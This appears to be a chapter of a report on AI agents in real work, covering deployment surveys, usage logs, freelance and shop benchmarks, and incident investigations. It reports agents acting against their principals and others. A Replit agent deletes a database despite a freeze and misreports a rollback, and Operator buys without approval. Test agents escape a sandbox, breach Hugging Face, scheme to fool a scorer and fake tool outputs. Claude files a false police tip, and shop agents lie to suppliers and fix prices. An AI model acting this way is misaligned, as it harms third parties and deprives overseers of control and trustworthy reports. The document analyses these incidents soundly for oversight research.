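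Whether training carries over to a new situation seems to depend on what it shares with the old one. Scout, trained on software and terminal work, still helped on biology tasks, but by only 3.1 points. Training against other kinds of cheating may also have improved GPT-6 Astra's conduct with planted targets, though the model may instead have learned to recognize such tests. But in Anthropic's reward hacking experiment, the benefit of safety training on chats did not carry over to the model's work as an agent.

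## Observation of agents in real work

In real work, people choose which tasks to give an agent, how long to leave it alone and whether the result is good enough, whereas a benchmark fixes the task, the harness and the standard of success before the agent starts. Researchers use logs to record users' choices, surveys to ask developers for their reasons, and trials on real tasks to test whether an employer or client would accept the work.

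Surveys, trials and logs each give a selective picture. Surveys reach developers who agree to answer, often because their agent worked well enough to keep. Trials need tasks that someone can package and grade. Logs cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate, so the success rate can fall while the agent improves if people start giving it harder tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 30% of its tasks are hard. Its overall success rate is 62%. A better model completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, but people now trust it enough that 70% of its tasks are hard. The overall rate drops to 55%.

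### What builders let agents do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed agent builders online. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Some of these agents served a few hundred people and others more than a million a day.

Of the 60 systems whose developers answered the question about steps, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. By the formula p^N, an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time. Frequent checks also give people a chance to stop an error before it spreads, although the experiments on oversight suggest that people often miss such errors.

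The interviews show how developers limit their agents' autonomy to make them more reliable. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. It completes each step on its own but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed environment with automatic tests.

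Builders also limited what a mistake could damage. One agent investigates software failures and writes bug reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. Other agents' changes must pass rule-based checks before leaving a test environment. Many teams released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and an expert was nearby.

When asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Yet 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. For the insurance agent, that feedback can be a delayed approval or a financial loss. Newer models didn't always help, and one team kept old models running because upgrades broke its agent.

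Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at Berkeley, online groups and their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the percentages as estimates for all deployed agents. The study also focuses on deployed systems, which leaves out projects that companies abandoned. If the abandoned projects had equally short runs and tight permissions, those restrictions can't explain why the others succeeded.

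### How people supervise a coding agent

Logs show that some users give agents more freedom than these builders do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers had built on the company's models. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped, but its longest stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

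That growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The inference is weaker than it sounds, because one stretch in a thousand is poor evidence about ordinary use, and a long run may only mean that the agent was stuck. To show that people could safely leave agents alone for longer, Anthropic would need to know how the long runs turned out.

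More experienced users gave Claude Code more autonomy but also interrupted it more often. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%.

These two trends are compatible, because a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user who has switched approval off must interrupt it. More interruptions may therefore reflect a different way of supervising rather than closer supervision. Anthropic interprets the shift as a gradual growth of trust, but notes that the product asked for approval by default, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. Users could also have switched approval off because they were tired of being asked. The experienced group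 also excludes people who tried Claude Code, disliked it and stopped, and they might never have trusted it with more.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has since published figures on whether delegated work succeeds. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices.

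A classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the true success rates could differ considerably from the reported ones. For example, if 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

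The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) stresses that researchers had chosen which tasks to delegate. If they did not delegate tasks they expected agents to fail, the rate for all two-to-four-hour research tasks would be lower.

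The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. A manager who knew only the 46% average would be too cautious about using agents for monitoring and far too trusting of their code.

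### Epoch AI's employee standard

The research group Epoch AI chose which tasks to give agents instead of studying what its staff delegated. In the earlier *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho tried agents on parts of his own job, and they failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the idea to five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

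Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In the terms used earlier, the limit was a fault that led to an error in the findings, and a reader relying on the report would have accepted that error. Delegating the experiment might save little time for someone who then had to find the mistake.

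The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information, even though it had many examples to follow.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met the employee standard. But Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once agents can do them keeps the test difficult, but it also means the result covers only the remaining work. The trial covers one small organization, so other employers could get quite different results.

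### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. It consists of 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers on Upwork, such as animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. Human judges compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good.

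The best rate has risen quickly. The last column below follows from the rates.

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

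Better models account for only part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, the limit was 24 hours and agents had more than 30 professional applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers had also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other models tested that month, because its output costs more.

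Earlier harness improvements had done little by themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents but still scored only about 4%. A reviewing agent probably helps more now that models can act on its criticism. It can also catch some of the failures that testers saw at the start. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, found that 35.7% of failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. Another 45.6% were not good enough for a paying client, which is harder for a model to recognize than an empty folder.

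The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an agent. It adjusted the automatic judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then used it on newer ones. The automatic judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture in place of a real rendering, which a judge could catch only by opening the model and inspecting it.

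The selection of projects limits how far the index's results apply to other work. Brand and Burnham explain that the index leans toward multimedia because its designers kept projects whose results people could assess by looking or listening. The agent also receives one complete brief with all the necessary files, so the index doesn't test whether it can clarify a request with a client or keep track of a conversation over several weeks. A rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that agents could replace 41.3% of freelancers.

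### Agents that run a shop

Running a business tests agents in a way that separate projects don't, because mistakes carry over from one day to the next. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2, none of which is hard on any one day.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck on something irrelevant, and seldom recovered. In one run, Sonnet decided that its business had closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. These failures weren't clearly linked to when the model's input filled up, so a shortage of memory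 doesn't explain them.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, directed customers' payments to an account it had invented, and gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one.

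The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less because it tended to approve the same generous requests. The shopkeeping agent was still too eager to please, and was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee mentioned that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

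Many of the customers worked at Anthropic and enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so the agent probably faced more manipulation than it would in an ordinary shop. Researchers also can't estimate from one shop how often such an agent would fail.

Later models earned much more in simulation, but profit is an incomplete measure of how well an agent runs a shop. In a revised version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with an average balance of about $8,000. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. Andon Labs reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers, and organized price-fixing when competing with other agents.

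### Real work and benchmark horizons

On METR's software tasks, the best agents have a 50% time horizon of about a working week. At OpenAI, they complete slightly under half of tasks that take two to four hours. Naam cites such differences to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what agents can do in practice, because benchmarks favor tasks that a program can grade. His figures imply an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. His benchmark estimate for the leading models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure.

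The ratio of 133 is far larger than the 33 he gets by comparing the same models on both sides, and the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch's capability index. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report that put the 80% horizon of public models at about 1.5 hours in early 2026. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached a little over four hours by September, roughly 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still large, but much of the ratio of 133 comes from the extrapolation.

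Differences in tasks and standards explain some of the remaining gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and reports that agents do worse on messier ones. Agents also score substantially lower when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks parts of it. METR times people who are about as new to the project as a freelancer or recent hire. An OpenAI researcher already knows the codebase and would finish sooner, so a task that takes her two hours may involve much more work than a two-hour task in METR's set.

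Impossible tasks could widen the gap further, an objection that Naam's critics have raised. Suppose success follows METR's curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of three hours. The 80% horizon is then 45 minutes. Now suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible at any length, perhaps because a file is missing. With t in hours, the success rate becomes

0.85 / (1 + t/3),

which falls to 80% at just 11 minutes. The 50% horizon drops only to 2.1 hours. An 80% horizon from real work can therefore be very short even if agents handle most long tasks well, and comparing it with a benchmark that has no impossible tasks exaggerates the difference in skill.

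A deeper problem with converting real work into a time horizon is that the kind of work can matter more than its length. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer, and may even have risen slightly. An agent can fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a professional, yet finish hours' worth of digital art in minutes. The kind of work also mattered more than its length at OpenAI, at least when comparing monitoring with code for serving models. Top scores on three benchmarks of professional work differed widely in February 2026. Brand and Burnham list 74% on tasks averaging seven hours, 30% on tasks averaging two hours, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, where projects averaged 29 hours.

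Naam's ratios therefore don't measure a single shortfall that applies to every job. An employer would learn more from success rates for each kind of work and a record of how often someone had to step in.

### What users worry about

*What 81,000 People Want from AI* (Huang et al., 2026) found that people who use AI also worry about its reliability. An AI interviewer asked about 80,000 users of Anthropic's Claude what they hoped for and feared from AI, and they raised unreliability most often, ahead of the effect on jobs. The question was about AI in general, so many may have had in mind a chatbot's wrong answers rather than an agent's actions. The sample also included only Claude users who agreed to be interviewed by an AI, and people who avoid AI may do so for other reasons.

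## Reports of incidents

An incident report reconstructs one occasion when an agent caused harm or nearly did. Such reports can prove that a kind of failure happens with real systems and real permissions, and the best of them trace the failure back through mistakes by people as well as agents. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents fail.

### Two accidents in 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which could change both the code and the live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the database's records on more than 1,200 executives. According to his posts on X, when he questioned the agent, it replied that it had deleted the records and wrongly told him that a rollback could not restore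 them. Lemkin later recovered the data with a rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

Lemkin's instruction was clear, but the freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and the harness still let the agent delete records. It is not known why the agent deleted them. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and many news reports repeated the word. But a model's later explanation is new text, not a record of what produced the command, and this agent was also wrong about the rollback.

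The other, smaller accident happened in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator had access to his account with the grocery service Instacart, which had his credit card on file. Operator ordered a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees and a tip, and Fowler learned of the order only afterward. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for approval before a purchase. The company acknowledged that Operator should have asked and said it was improving the safeguards.

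It is unclear whether Operator misinterpreted a request to find eggs as a request to buy them, or interpreted it correctly but failed to stop at the checkout. Either way, the approval step failed because it relied on the model to determine when approval was needed. If the payment service had blocked every charge until Fowler confirmed it, the safeguard would not have depended on the model's judgment.

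### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

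Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, but could install software through an internal package server. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

The agents found that they could use the package server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents sent destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud service only as dry runs, which simulate an action without carrying it out.

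METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were instances of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's reconstruction also describes how a false belief about the scorer spread among the agents. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to compute the flags without using the intended flaws, and submitting those flags would have earned them passing scores. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer,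 and according to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving notes on the package server since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know of the board or its importance, even though the June responders had identified it.

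Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, after another internal alert led it to files where they had stored Hugging Face credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same sequence.

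OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests, shut down the research model and removed the package server from the agents' environment. In preliminary experiments, it found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with its products' instructions and harness. It also found that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both results come from OpenAI alone. A flag helps only if it blocks the action or someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert did not lead anyone to stop the test.

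### What remains disputed about the break-in

The attribution to OpenAI's agents is solid. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files, and had found the same outside storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

The two investigations infer different motives from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. METR thinks they were trying more to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Better protection for answer keys would address the motive OpenAI describes, but agents trying to understand the scorer would still have a reason to break in.

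The accounts also seem to conflict over whether agents tampered with the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had replaced a tool's real output with a false one. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. All the false outputs METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An investigator who relies on transcripts therefore needs a second record that the agent can't alter, such as the victim's logs.

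OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct partly to training. When it reviewed past training, it found cases in which a model earned a reward after probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and this probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier experiments on reward hacking. But the evidence is a trend within one run that OpenAI examined afterward, and METR's investigation did not cover the cause of the behavior.

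### A false tip to the police

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did much less damage. The company reported that Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool.

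On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details from Anthropic's report. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, with access to the live internet. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On a page about the murder, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to recall "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

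The tip ended up in the website's spam, so nobody investigated it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and is changing its training.

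This was mainly a failure of specification. The instructions listed forbidden actions but missed one, a weakness shared by Weld and Etzioni's rules for planning programs. A short rule against changing anything on a live site would have covered the tip form, and software that blocked submissions could have enforced it. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the case of the model that reached paid data without paying better than it fits the false tip, which no instruction clearly prohibited.

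Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can check the impact only when an affected organization comes forward, as the Philadelphia police did.

### What collections of incidents count

Public databases gather such cases from news reports and other published accounts. The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI, numbers each event, links it to the reports about it and labels the parties as "alleged". Incident 1499, for example, concerns a law firm's alleged use of an Anthropic system and has two reports attached. The number of reports indicates how much publicity an incident received and does not measure the damage it caused.

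Short entries can also simplify the cause. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, gives misconfigured test environments as the cause of an earlier set of incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected. Anthropic also calls the models' conduct misaligned. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked. A researcher who tallied causes from the database would record only the configuration error.

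Another problem is deciding what to count as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident, as several (the agents also misused accounts at other companies and attacked OpenAI's own systems), or as 700 if each misbehaving agent is counted separately.

Even a perfect list of published incidents would not give a failure rate. The expected number of reports is

R = N × f × d × p,

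where N is the number of runs, f the share that end in a harmful failure, d the share of those failures that somebody notices, and p the share of noticed failures that somebody publishes. Suppose agents complete a million runs in one year with a failure rate of one in 10,000, and a tenth of the failures reach the public. That gives ten reports. If use grows to five million runs the next year and the failure rate halves, there are 25 reports, although each run has become safer.

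Publicity and company policy affect the last two factors. The false tip had no effect but became national news because of a murder investigation, while an agent that quietly deletes a folder may never appear in any database. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so these reports show what the company found and chose to disclose. A company that searches harder will also look worse because it finds more incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that few other developers are known to have matched.

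Companies sometimes report the total number of runs, but this may be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, or about one incident per 47,000 runs. But a model could attack a real organization only in a run that was mistakenly connected to the internet. If, for example, 300 of the runs had that fault, the rate among them would be one in 100, which is more relevant to anyone who puts such an agent online.

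In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 of them, roughly 1% to 4%, took part in the attack. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Neither figure is the probability that the next agent will attack something, because these agents were recruiting one another.

Security vendors also publish counts. The data security company Cyera, for example, collected 188 cases. Vendors have a commercial reason to count generously, but their lists can still provide leads. A researcher using one would need to find the original account of each case, confirm that an agent took the action, remove duplicates, and separate harm to users from demonstrations by security researchers.

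### Who investigates

Aviation handles accidents and near misses separately. In the United States, an airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board is independent of the airlines and the regulator. Manufacturers and airlines provide experts, but the board decides on the probable cause and publishes it. Pilots and controllers can report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. NASA warns that these voluntary reports don't show how common a problem is. Accident rates are based on the compulsory reports, with the number of accidents divided by the hours or flights that airlines have flown.

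Reporting of incidents involving AI agents is mostly voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. But its category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, and none of the incidents described here caused either.

METR's work on the Hugging Face case is the nearest equivalent to an accident investigation so far. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting 16 days after the attack ended. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with them on seven questions. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, which an accident board would consider central. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but METR stated that no redaction had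 removed information important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

METR substantially revised its report after it gained access to more transcripts. On its first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third it received 1,196, chosen by a broader search. This was too much text for the three reviewers to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

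METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgment calls in drafting. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about future invitations. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work.
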